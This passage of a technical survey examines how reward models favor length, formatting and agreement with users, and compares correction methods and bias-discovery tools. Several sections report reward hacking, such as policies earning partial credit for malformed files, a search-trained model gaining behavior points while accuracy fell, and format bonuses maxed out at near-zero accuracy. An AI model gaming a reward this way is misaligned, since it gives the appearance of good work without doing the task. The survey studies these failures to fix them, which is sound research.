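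The theorem makes the separation reliable, but it defines the bias-free factors as those independent of S. If better answers are longer, the amount of correct content isn't independent of length, so it is grouped with the factors to discard. The guarantee therefore has the same weakness as the independence penalty.

Their second theorem needs no recorded feature, only several raters whose biases differ. Suppose one rater's scores depend on correctness, clarity and length, and another's on correctness, clarity and tone. Only correctness and clarity influence both. The theorem shows that data from enough raters identify the shared factors, provided that each rater's score is a linear function of the factors and that both the responses and the raters' weights vary sufficiently. For the shared factors to be the right ones, two further conditions have to hold:

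- Every rater responds to every legitimate factor.
- No illegitimate factor influences every rater.

The second condition looks doubtful for style, since the preference for longer answers is widespread. If tables impressed every rater, the method would treat them as legitimate. The first condition is doubtful too. If a table helped beginners but made no difference to experts, the method would discard that benefit as a personal bias.

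The paper's practical method, CARD, covers only the case where the feature is recorded. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each text and then reconstructs it, and penalizes any dependence between S and the bias-free part of the compressed text. It then trains a reward model on that part alone. In a simulation with known factors, the recovered factors matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

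Ng and colleagues also ran versions of the sycophancy and concept tests in which the correlation in the test data differed from the one in training. They report each method's lowest accuracy across all strengths of that correlation. On the sycophancy test, CARD's lowest accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 54 percent for the causal reward model of Wang and colleagues, 47 percent for an ordinary reward model and 49 percent for random scores. On shoe reviews, the figures in the same order were 60, 34, 31 and 49 percent.

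The split seems to account for only a small part of the improvement on shoe reviews. A reward model trained on all of the autoencoder's factors, including the spurious ones, already had a worst result of 55 percent. Discarding the spurious factors added 5 of the 29 points gained over the ordinary model, but it also lowered the bias score from 0.42 to 0.15.

### Fairness constraints on the reward

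Veitch and colleagues point out that when the unwanted factor is a protected attribute, independence conditions correspond to criteria from fairness research. Predictions that are independent of the attribute satisfy demographic parity, and predictions that are independent of it among cases with the same true outcome satisfy equalized odds. Counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

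Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, impose constraints with these names on a reward model. Their method, Faro, is the most literal transfer of the fairness idea, because the attribute S it protects is still demographic, such as the gender of the user or of a person in the prompt. A second attribute U, such as age, is unrestricted, meaning that the model may take it into account. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the response the rater preferred. The three constraints limit differences between groups in the average of p:

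- Demographic parity compares the groups as a whole.
- Equalized odds compares them separately among pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks incorrectly. The usual definition sorts cases by the true outcome instead.
- "Counterfactual fairness" compares them separately at each value of U.

The last constraint requires parity among cases with the same U. It isn't counterfactual in the sense of Kusner and colleagues, because it doesn't compare the reward with what it would have been if someone's gender had been different. All three constraints concern how well the model agrees with raters in each group, so a model can satisfy them and still change a response's reward when the group in the prompt changes.

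Training adds each constraint violation to the loss, with a multiplier that grows as long as the violation lasts. To save computation, it compares every group with one reference group instead of comparing every pair of groups. Choi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the remaining violation is at most the chosen tolerance plus some slack. Longer training reduces part of this slack, but another part shrinks only as the smallest group gets more data.

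On US census data about employment, an ordinary classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.037. Adjusting its decisions after training reduced the gap to 0.026, and Faro reduced it to 0.007 with slightly better accuracy. The language model experiment used PRISM, a set of preferences with demographic information about the raters, for training and BBQ, which includes ambiguous questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, for testing. The bias score of Gemma-2-2b fell from 14.73 to 6.81 under demographic parity, 12.96 under equalized odds and 10.55 under the third constraint, while accuracy on the ambiguous questions changed by about a point or less. These results are compared with the original language model rather than with an unconstrained reward model trained on the same preferences, so they don't show how much of the change came from the constraints.

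The unrestricted attribute could be useful for style. In the table example, a rating is R = 2C + 0.8·S, where C is comprehension and S is now 1 for a table. Among responses that readers understand equally well, those with tables get 0.8 points more. If we treated comprehension as unrestricted and required equal rewards for tables and prose at each level of comprehension, the extra 0.8 points would violate the constraint, and the path-specific reward, 2C, would satisfy it.

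This works because content affects the example's ratings only through comprehension. Suppose raters also valued content directly, so that R = 2C + Q + 0.8·S. A response with Q = 3 and a suitable table reaches a comprehension of 2.0, as does a prose response with Q = 4. The prose response deserves one point more for its content, but the constraint would push the two rewards together. To avoid this, one would have to hold content fixed as well, and measure comprehension for every response in the training data.

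### Paths and assumptions compared

| Method | What it blocks | Main assumption | Could a permitted path stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence penalty, Wang and colleagues | Every path from the feature to the reward, and any credit for content that is correlated with the feature | Content and the feature have no common cause, and content does not affect the feature | Not as published. The penalty would have to compare responses with equal comprehension |
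| Moved responses, *RRM* | Influence of features that have nothing to do with the prompt | The network does not confine its bias to relevant responses | In principle, for tables that suit the prompt, but the added comparisons do not teach this |
| Rewritten pairs, Kim and colleagues | Influence of length, repetition and format at fixed content | Rewrites preserve content, and the reference model judges it correctly at equal length | Yes, if the longer version wins whenever it helps readers |
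| CausalRM, Yang and colleagues | Whatever training keeps out of the causal part | Unwanted features predict raters' choices too weakly to survive the limit on information | Possibly, but the developer cannot choose which one |
| CARD, Ng and colleagues | Every factor that depends on the recorded feature | The feature affects the unwanted factors strongly enough, and legitimate content is independent of it | No, since help from the feature depends on the feature |
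| Faro, Choi and colleagues | Differences between groups in average agreement with raters, overall or at each value of an unrestricted attribute | The data record the attributes, and every group is large enough | Yes, if the unrestricted attribute is a measured mediator, such as comprehension, and content is held fixed |

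## When is style both a bias and a real merit?

Developers could adapt some of these retraining methods so that the reward model still rewards style when it helps the reader, but they would first have to know when it does. This is hardest to judge for length and formatting, because a longer answer or a neat table often both helps the reader and impresses the rater.

### Good and bad reasons to prefer a style

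One good reason to prefer a style is that it helps people understand. *What Wins a Vote?*, the study of the French voting site Compar:IA, cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and visual pointers in teaching materials improved, on average, how well people remembered and applied the material. The participants were learning a subject rather than choosing between two answers, so the finding applies only partly to votes on responses.

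The user may also have asked for a particular style. Someone who requests a Word document has no use for plain text saved with a .docx extension. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes policies that increasingly exploited such shortcuts, because a simulated user that judged only the text still gave partial credit for malformed files. A response can also be longer because it has more necessary content, as when instructions have twelve steps rather than three.

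The bad reasons are clearest in experiments that measure something besides preference. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations of three lengths, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

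Apparent effort may matter too. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares chatbot answers that appeared gradually on screen with stored answers that appeared at once. The instant answers did worse in votes, by about 19 percentage points for short answers and 48 for long ones, although a separate test did not confirm that the penalty grows with length. Voters may have assumed that the instant answers took no effort.

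Some features belong on both lists. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's own, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone is informative when the confidence is justified. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the fullest AI-written explanations had both effects. Judges who saw them were more confident in their wrong answers than judges in the baseline condition (3.90 against 3.46 on average), but their confidence was also a somewhat better guide to whether they were right.

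People can also like a presentation that gives them no measurable benefit. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) found no significant difference in comprehension or workload between AI comments in a document's margin and a separate chat window. Yet 17 of the 26 participants ranked the margin notes first, and 12 described them as easier and more intuitive. Nothing misled these readers, so calling their preference a bias seems harsh, but a rule that gives credit only for comprehension would ignore it.

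### What 137,293 French votes show

Most data on style consist of preferences alone. On Compar:IA, which the French government runs, the two models stay anonymous until the vote, and visitors can continue the conversation before they decide. *What Wins a Vote?* analyzes 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner, and measures only the text that was visible at the time of each vote. Its regression is an extended Bradley–Terry model:

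P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ_f γ_f · Δ_f)

Here β is the strength of each model, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in feature f, in standard deviations, and γ_f is that feature's association with winning. Each model has its own β, so the associations don't simply reflect models that both format heavily and win often. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation.

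| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

An even chance of winning becomes 54 percent when the odds rise by 19 percent, and about 53 percent when they rise by 11 percent. Most estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the regression divides their shared association among them. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. On those votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4 percent before length and language were added to the regression, so the fair comparison for 11.0 is 20.4.

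Length itself was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds in the full regression. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words within 50-word stretches, was associated with 16.8 percent higher odds and hardly depended on answer length. Readability added little.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more ranks. Models that format heavily fell, including gpt-oss-120b, which dropped 48 places. Several models that write more concisely rose, including GPT-5.3, which gained 43. The live site uses a different snapshot of the votes. In July 2026, switching on its own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. A prior expectation that GPT-5.3 would lead is not independent evidence for the adjusted ranking, though it will make that ranking seem more plausible.

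The study compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 38 of the models. Its rank correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting, and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks and slightly raised it with rankings from LMArena, another voting site, but chance could explain each of these differences. The benchmarks therefore don't show that the adjusted ranking is the better measure of capability. The Epoch comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose ranks changed most noticeably on the live site.

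A clearer result would not have settled whether formatting is a bias. If capable models happen to format more, formatting predicts capability even when it doesn't help the reader, so removing it can lower the correlation. A benchmark that checks final answers also doesn't measure whether a table makes a correct answer easier to follow.

### Bias or signal?

Presentation may sway voters regardless of content, in which case the adjustment removes a bias. But better models may organize their answers more clearly, and then the adjustment removes part of what makes those answers better. The votes fit either explanation.

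*What Wins a Vote?* reports three checks, none of which separates bias from merit. Models that format more have higher raw ratings (r = 0.60), which is expected under either explanation. Bold text has its strongest association among the lowest-rated models, at 20.3 percent compared with 13.5 percent among the highest-rated. Bold text may make up for weak content, but the ratings come from the same votes as the association. The change in a model's rating after adjustment correlates at −0.98 with how much it formats, which confirms only that the adjustment works as designed.

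In a regression with only formatting features, bold text was associated with 30.1 percent higher odds of winning when voters had seen one exchange, and 7.4 percent higher odds when they had seen several. Voters may rely on appearances when they know little about the two models. But bold text could also be most useful for navigating a first answer, and because users chose whether to continue, the two groups may differ in other ways.

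The pattern across tasks is some evidence that style really helps. Code blocks were associated with 13.1 percent higher odds of being preferred for coding requests but 6.1 percent lower odds for writing requests, as one would expect if voters liked them where they were useful. However, bold text had a positive estimate in eight of the nine kinds of task. The study also sorted prompts into tasks using keyword rules that nobody has validated on these data.

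The study calls for an experiment that varies formatting at random while keeping the content the same. This would show whether formatting itself wins votes, but not whether it wins them by helping voters or by impressing them, because both explanations can predict the same ratings after every edit, as the rival equations for the table example do.

Longer medical answers raise the same problem. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models*, which concerns hip replacement, doubling an answer's word count was associated with 16 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating and 34 times the odds of a higher comprehensiveness rating. Longer answers usually do cover more, but the assessors saw the full answers, so the length itself may also have impressed them.

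### Corrections that go too far

If part of style's influence is legitimate, removing all of it discards useful information, and training against a feature can reverse the bias. This reversal appears in how reward models score the padded mathematics answers that Fein and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

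| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded | Padded, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy falls 25 points when the correct answer is padded, leaving it not far above chance. The padded answers were written by a language model told to be much more verbose, so a reward model could reasonably score them below the concise ones, but scoring them below wrong answers is much harder to defend.

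The repair removes one direction from the reward model's internal representation. Fein and colleagues subtract the average internal state for concise correct answers from the average for padded ones, and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. They then replace each internal state h with

h − (p · h)p

which has no component along p. This works against either bias, because it removes the length signal whether the model rewards or punishes it. Accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point in the four newer models. DeBERTa fell below 50 percent on padded answers, so its earlier 83.7 percent must have come from their length. The repair still treats length as wholly bad, but little is lost that way in grade-school mathematics, where correctness is what matters.

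A bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to correct, because agreement is a merit when the user is right. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. AllenAI-Llama-8B favored the suggestion 99.6 percent of the time when it was right and 58.3 percent when it was wrong. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce the model's preference for wrong suggestions without also reducing its preference for right ones or causing other damage.

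The repair gave a better result for hedging. On exam questions from 57 subjects, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored a plain correct answer above the same answer with an expression of uncertainty 99.8 percent of the time when it could pick out the correct answer, and 98.7 percent of the time when it couldn't. After the repair, these figures fell to 69.6 and 49.7 percent. The model's general bias against hedging had hidden a sensible difference, which is that it favored the plain answer more often when it could pick out the correct one.

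Bu and colleagues looked for overcorrection on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. They compared four reward models: an ordinary one, two that correct for length (ODIN and a model trained on length-balanced data), and their own, which gives length a weight that depends on the prompt. The table shows how often each model disagreed with the human choice.

| Reward model | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
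|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced training data | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the first group length-sensitive and describe its questions as calling for detail. But they formed the group by checking which answer people had chosen, so it would also include questions where a person was merely impressed by padding. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would get everything in the first column right and everything in the second wrong. Any correction for length therefore tends to move errors from the second column to the first, whether or not it removes anything legitimate.

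The policies trained on these reward models provide better evidence. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. The ODIN policy won 26 percent of the comparisons and lost 40 percent on length-sensitive prompts, but won 30 percent and lost 22 percent on the other prompts. A general bias toward length in GPT-4o would have hurt the ODIN policy's shorter answers in both groups, so the two groups of prompts seem to differ in how much detail they need. The policy trained with the prompt-dependent weight won more often than it lost in both groups.

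### Three remedies for the same table

A developer can keep the merit and drop the bias in at least three ways: measure what the style is supposed to achieve and give credit only for that, count style or ignore it depending on the prompt, or count style only when the answer is right. In the table example, a table adds 1.0 point through comprehension if the content suits one, and always adds 0.8 points through impression. The next table shows what a table would add to the reward under each rule.

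| Rule | Right answer, useful table | Right answer, useless table | Wrong answer, useless table |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Credit for comprehension only | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt decides, tables allowed | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prompt decides, tables not allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Style counts only if the answer is right | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Credit for comprehension is a path-specific rule, because it keeps one of the table's two influences and blocks the other. The other remedies, in this form, are interaction rules, which multiply everything that style adds by a second variable:

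r = q + w · s

Here q is the reward without style, s is what style adds, and w depends on the prompt or on whether the answer is right. If w is always 0 or 1, such a rule matches a path-specific one if style acts only through permitted paths when w is 1 and only through forbidden paths when w is 0. The example doesn't meet this condition, because a table that helps the reader also impresses the rater.

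### Measuring what the style is for

If a reward model gives credit only for comprehension, then comprehension is a resolving variable, which means that style is allowed to affect the reward through it. The developer then has to measure comprehension for every response. If correctness is the intermediate variable instead, a program can sometimes check it, but rewarding only correctness gives no credit for making a correct answer clear.

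*Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to produce slides, comes closer to measuring comprehension. As one part of the reward, a second language model sees only the finished slides and has to guess the instructions behind them. The score is

0.40 · topic + 0.25 · audience + 0.15 · number of slides + 0.20 · themes

where each term measures how well the guess matches the original instructions. Slides that nobody can follow should make the instructions hard to guess. But a title slide that states the topic and the audience could earn 0.65 by itself, and guessing the number of slides requires no understanding of them. A layout that a language model follows easily may also confuse a person.

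Steyvers and colleagues' design is a better template for measuring people. Participants answered the exam questions themselves and also estimated the probability that the language model was right. Researchers can therefore distinguish an explanation that improves people's judgment from one that only makes them more confident. However, the design is expensive, since the two main experiments took 301 paid participants. A developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons would have to measure a sample and train a model to predict the rest. That model would also have to identify which content suits a table.

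### Letting the prompt decide

Permission is easiest to justify when the prompt states it. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* handles requested file formats with a gate, a factor that can set the whole reward to zero:

R = 1[valid file] · R_content

The bracket is 1 if the requested file exists and opens properly, and 0 otherwise. During training, the reward kept rising with this check but collapsed after step 40 without it. The rule permits a particular path, from format through compliance with the request to reward, so it is path-specific as well as prompt-dependent. It works because a program can check whether a file is valid.

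Most prompts don't say how long the answer should be or whether it should contain a table. Bu and colleagues' method learns the weight of length from people's choices, so it also learns where people are easily impressed. If padding impressed readers most in answers to legal questions, the method would give length more weight there. Bu and colleagues lengthened and shortened answers in several categories of forum posts, and found that the method's reliance on length varied across categories as people's did. This shows that the method tracks people's preferences for length, whatever the reasons for them.

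The accuracy gain also depended on the starting model. On WebGPT, the method beat the uncorrected reward model when both started from Vicuna-7B. With Llama-3-8B, it agreed with people 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for the uncorrected model. With Vicuna-13B, the figures were 62.9 and 63.3 percent. The method beat ODIN in all these comparisons, so varying the weight by prompt still looks better than discarding length everywhere.

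### Credit for style only when the answer is right

The third remedy comes mainly from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a language model trained to answer questions by searching for information. One version of its reward added four behavior terms to a correctness score: credit for support from the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

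The model could earn the behavior points without answering correctly. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 percent to 19.9 percent. A simpler case in the same book involves a small format bonus for putting the answer in the required box. When that bonus is easier to earn than the reward for solving the problem, the format score can rise to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

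Verma's solution multiplies the behavior terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

R = F + F · σ(F) · b

F is the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1, and b is the sum of the behavior terms. When F is 0, b has no effect, so completely wrong answers escape the penalties however many searches they took. b counts at 31 percent of its value when F is 0.5 and at 73 percent when F is 1. Training without the gate did not fail but gave worse results, and a gate with a constant weight gave the worst. The evidence on the individual behavior terms is incomplete, because one run ran out of memory and Verma paused another.

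*H²R* (2026) tests a stricter gate on mathematics. A correct solution gets 0.6 points plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning, and an incorrect one gets nothing. Accuracy was 45.65 percent with this gate, 41.30 percent with a softer one and 39.13 percent with none. Reasoning quality differs from style but poses a similar danger, because a wrong solution can also look well reasoned.

A gate gives no guidance when almost every answer is wrong, since nothing then earns credit. Verma recommends imitation training, partial credit or easier questions first. *CAS* (2026) instead puts a limit on what format can contribute:

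| Answer | Correct format | Answer marked, other format faults | Answer not marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

A beginner can thus learn the format before it can solve anything, and no wrong answer ever scores higher than a right one.

These rules work well against a policy that uses style to hide wrong answers. But a useless table in a correct answer still gets its 0.8 points for impression. The rules also give no credit for good style in wrong answers. Fein and colleagues hold that a wrong answer that admits uncertainty should score above the same answer without the admission, but a strict gate gives both zero. The rules also need a test of correctness, which hardly exists for a letter of condolence or career advice.

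### Quality first, then length

Several methods apply the same idea to brevity. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares giving a bonus to all short answers with giving it only to correct ones. Limiting the bonus to correct answers led to higher accuracy and shorter answers. When all short answers got the bonus, a short wrong answer could receive about as much reward as a long correct one, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers.

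*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance. Its method instead compares lengths only among the correct answers to a prompt, and penalizes length more when a larger share of the answers are correct.

Open-ended questions have no correct answers, so the bonus can't be restricted to correct responses. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) replace correctness with a comparison among responses to the same prompt. In the kind of training they study, the policy writes a group of 16 responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

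Adding a bonus for brevity to the rewards can reverse these signs. Suppose that in a group of four responses, the short ones get 0.10 extra points. The advantages below are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Response | Quality reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, long | 0.62 | +0.03 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| 2, short | 0.60 | +0.01 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| 3, short | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.68 | +0.04 |
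| 4, long | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.56 | −0.08 |

Training would now discourage the best response and encourage the third-best, even though the best one's reward hasn't changed. Weng and colleagues applied an existing length-control method to stored responses. It reversed 11.73 percent of the signs with graded rewards, but only 0.30 percent when they converted the rewards to yes-or-no values.

Their own method calculates the advantage A from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

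A′ = A + λ · h

The term h lies between 0 and 1. It is above zero only for responses that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for that group. The strength λ is larger when the responses in that group are close in quality. In the example, only response 2 gets a bonus, and every advantage keeps its original sign.

With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the method produced responses 32 percent shorter than those from training on quality alone and kept 102.0 percent of the improvement in average benchmark score. Two competing methods kept about 75 percent at similar lengths. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the method kept 98.4 percent and the other two kept about 70 percent. These lengths include the reasoning before the answer, so they don't show how much shorter the visible answers became.

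The averages also obscure a drop in instruction following. Training GLM-4.7-Flash on quality alone raised its creative writing score from 47.5 to 80.6 but lowered its instruction-following score from 53.0 to 40.1. The method with length control scored 81.8 and 39.0, so it preserved both the gain and the loss from the quality reward.

That quality reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B in the main experiments. In Fein and colleagues' test, padding the correct answer lowered this reward model's accuracy from 75.2 to 67.7 percent. The "quality" that determines which responses training encourages may therefore already include a judgment about length. Weng and colleagues' interaction rule, which counts brevity only for responses of above-average quality, can't correct a bias in the measure of quality. A path-specific quality reward could correct it, but the developer would again have to find out which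 extra words help the reader.

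## How would such a rule be written down, and would a simpler one do?

To write the rule for a feature, a developer has to state a permitted path, a blocked path, a reference value, a variable to measure and a test that would show a violation. Here is one possible version for length, table layout and agreement with the user's stated opinion.

| | Length | Table layout | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
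| Permitted path | length → comprehension → reward, and length → compliance with a requested limit → reward | table → comprehension → reward | opinion → explanation this user needs → reward |
| Blocked path | length → impression of effort → reward | table → impression → reward | opinion → pleasure at being agreed with → reward |
| Reference value | Median length of a fixed set of answers to the same prompt | Plain prose | The same prompt without the opinion |
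| Variable to measure | What readers understand, and whether the answer keeps to the limit | What readers understand | Whether the answer is correct, and whether it deals with the opinion |
| Test | Add sentences that repeat earlier ones. The score should not rise. | Put content that does not suit a table into one. The score should not rise. | Add a wrong opinion to the prompt. The correct answer's lead over the wrong one should not shrink. |

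Each feature also needs a definition that a program can apply. Shinoda and colleagues, for example, count length in characters. The answers used to calculate the reference length have to stay fixed during training, because otherwise a policy that wrote longer answers would also raise the reference length.

Agreement depends on the prompt as well as the response, so one can change it without editing the response. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it is probably Sydney. This opinion may legitimately affect the reward, since an answer that explains the common mistake helps this user more than most. For the test, the two answers should therefore be bare statements, "Canberra" and "Sydney". Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so the test has to compare leads:

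D = [r(x₁, correct) − r(x₁, wrong)] − [r(x₀, correct) − r(x₀, wrong)]

Here x₁ is the prompt with the opinion and x₀ is the prompt without it. If Canberra leads by 2.0 points without the opinion and by 0.5 with it, D is −1.5. D should also be zero when the user guesses Canberra, because a reward model that rewards agreement is biased even when the user is right. The test doesn't work for matters of taste, where no answer is correct and agreeing may be what the user asked for.

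### Measuring bias and overcorrection together

A reward model that ignored tables altogether would pass the table test. To catch overcorrection as well, one can compare the change in score with the change in what readers understand:

V = [r(x, y′) − r(x, y)] − k · [C(y′) − C(y)]

Here y′ is the edited response, C is measured comprehension, and k is the number of points that one unit of comprehension is worth, which is 2 in the running example. A positive V means the reward model gives the feature too much credit, and a negative V means it gives too little.

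| Edit | V for uncorrected ratings | V if formatting never counts | V for the path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, from prose to a table | 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 | 0 − 1.0 = −1.0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Response B, from prose to a table | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A developer could estimate k by editing content instead of layout. In the example, one more unit of correct content raises comprehension by 0.5 and the rating by 1.0, which gives k = 2. This works only if raters value content solely for what it helps them understand.

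### Who sets the permissions?

Raters' choices in the training data can't determine which features a reward model may use, because those choices already contain the influences in dispute. Different groups of raters would also permit different things. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two OpenAI reward models, one trained on the preferences of general users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies well. They trained a language model to write rubrics (lists of grading criteria) and rewarded it when a second model, grading with the rubric, reproduced the reward model's preferences.

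The general users' rubric favored answers that confirm the user's premise in a confident tone, and it favored concrete output even with "minor inaccuracies". The experts' rubric penalized invented details and long lists of options. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so taste doesn't explain the whole contrast. Still, if general users wrote the list of permitted features, it might well include agreement with the user.

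Users could also set permissions for themselves. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed people plain-language descriptions of what a preference model had inferred from each of their choices and let them correct these inferences. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the corrections improved predictions of the participants' other choices. The method may be harder to apply to chatbot answers, where the dimensions it found captured about 6 percent of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines. A user who deletes "prefers longer answers" also removes length as a feature entirely, even where it helps.

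Most prompts don't specify a style, so the developer has to set a default. Some disagreements about the default are factual, such as whether tables help beginners, and a comprehension test can settle those. Others are about whether the impression a response makes should count at all. A user who asks for a sales pitch has decided that it should for that prompt. But giving a user the agreement they want on a medical question may harm them, which is a good reason for the developer to refuse.

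Many disagreements about which features should count won't affect training. Response A beats response B whether or not impression counts, so people who disagree about impression can accept the same ranking. Someone who wants to ignore formatting entirely would prefer B. When rules rank a pair differently like this, the dominance objection from fairness research is a reason to compare the answers each rule leads to instead of arguing from principle.

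### Finding features that nobody listed

A specification covers only the features someone thought to include. Fein and colleagues, for instance, found that reward models also favor the styles of particular language models, which a list of formatting features would not cover.

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model, the explainer, to name the behaviors that a reward model responds to:

1. The explainer reads a prompt with a higher-scored and a lower-scored response, and proposes behaviors that might explain the difference, such as restating an equation before solving it.
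2. Another language model adds the behavior to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one.
3. The reward model scores the rewrites. A behavior passes if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
4. The explainer trains on the results, so that it proposes more behaviors like those that passed.

On the reward model FsfairX, 48 percent of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 32 percent before the last step and 36 percent for GPT-4o without special training. The others failed because the explanation was wrong or the rewrite was poor.

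Even a pass can be hard to interpret. In one of the printed examples, the proposed behavior was asking the user what type of wave they meant. Adding such a question to a weak answer raised its score by 2.47 points, but removing one from a good answer lowered the score by only 0.31. The question added to the weak answer also replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, which may account for part of the gain.

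To find biases, *RewardExplainer* keeps a behavior only if it passes both tests and the reward model disagrees with the human label on that pair. For one reward model, this produced six suspected biases: padding, prestigious wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise-sounding uncertainty. Requiring disagreement with the human label makes sense for finding the reward model's own mistakes, but it misses biases that the raters share. If a table leads both the raters and the reward model to prefer a response, the method doesn't flag the table.

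The method then inserts each suspect behavior into losing responses and retrains the reward model on the results. On a benchmark of reward hacking, accuracy for the same reward model rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, though the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2. Because the behavior appears only in the losing response, every new pair lowers its weight, even below zero, which is a drawback for features with some merit. *RewardExplainer* mixes in an equal number of ordinary pairs, which may limit this overcorrection.

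Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, replace the human label with a language model's judgment. Their program proposes features, rewrites responses with and without each one, and varies the most promising features over several rounds. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model gives higher scores on average to responses with it and the language model judge prefers the versions without it. Starting from a typing error in one sampled response, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often gives higher scores to text with three spaces between words. The search also led the researchers to test invented details about fictitious events, which raised the score by 2.52 points on average.

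They also found that this reward model had no clear preference for lists on a broad mix of prompts (0.02 points) but a strong one on requests for how-to guides (2.30 points). Lists probably do help readers follow instructions, so this preference may be worth keeping. But the judge assesses each feature on average. If a feature helps in most responses and only impresses in the rest, the judge will probably approve it, and the search will not report the part that should be blocked.

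Testing against known correct answers avoids depending on anyone's taste. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, add suspected biases to wrong answers and check whether a language model acting as judge makes more mistakes. Starting from seven known biases, they found between 14 and 48 per judge, including a preference for novel information. They counted any bias that raised the error rate at all, so some of these may be noise. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also do without a prepared list, by using the reward model itself to search for its failures.

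All of these searches produce a feature and, at best, its total effect. Someone still has to work out which paths the effect takes.

### Errors that average out in every group

The alternatives to a path-specific rule differ mainly in what they take as the standard. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) takes human labels. Its method, CallM, starts from a language model's confidence f that a person would prefer the first of two answers, a numerical representation of the texts, and a set of labeled comparisons. For a group g, such as comparisons in which the first answer is longer, it defines bias as

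bias(g) = max over I of |E[Y − f | g, f in I]|

Y is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and I is a range of confidence, such as 60 to 70 percent. The aim is multicalibration, meaning that these errors roughly average out in every group at once. CallM adjusts the confidences after the judge produces them. The paper proves a bound on the remaining bias for any group whose pattern of errors the representation captures, even if nobody has named the group.

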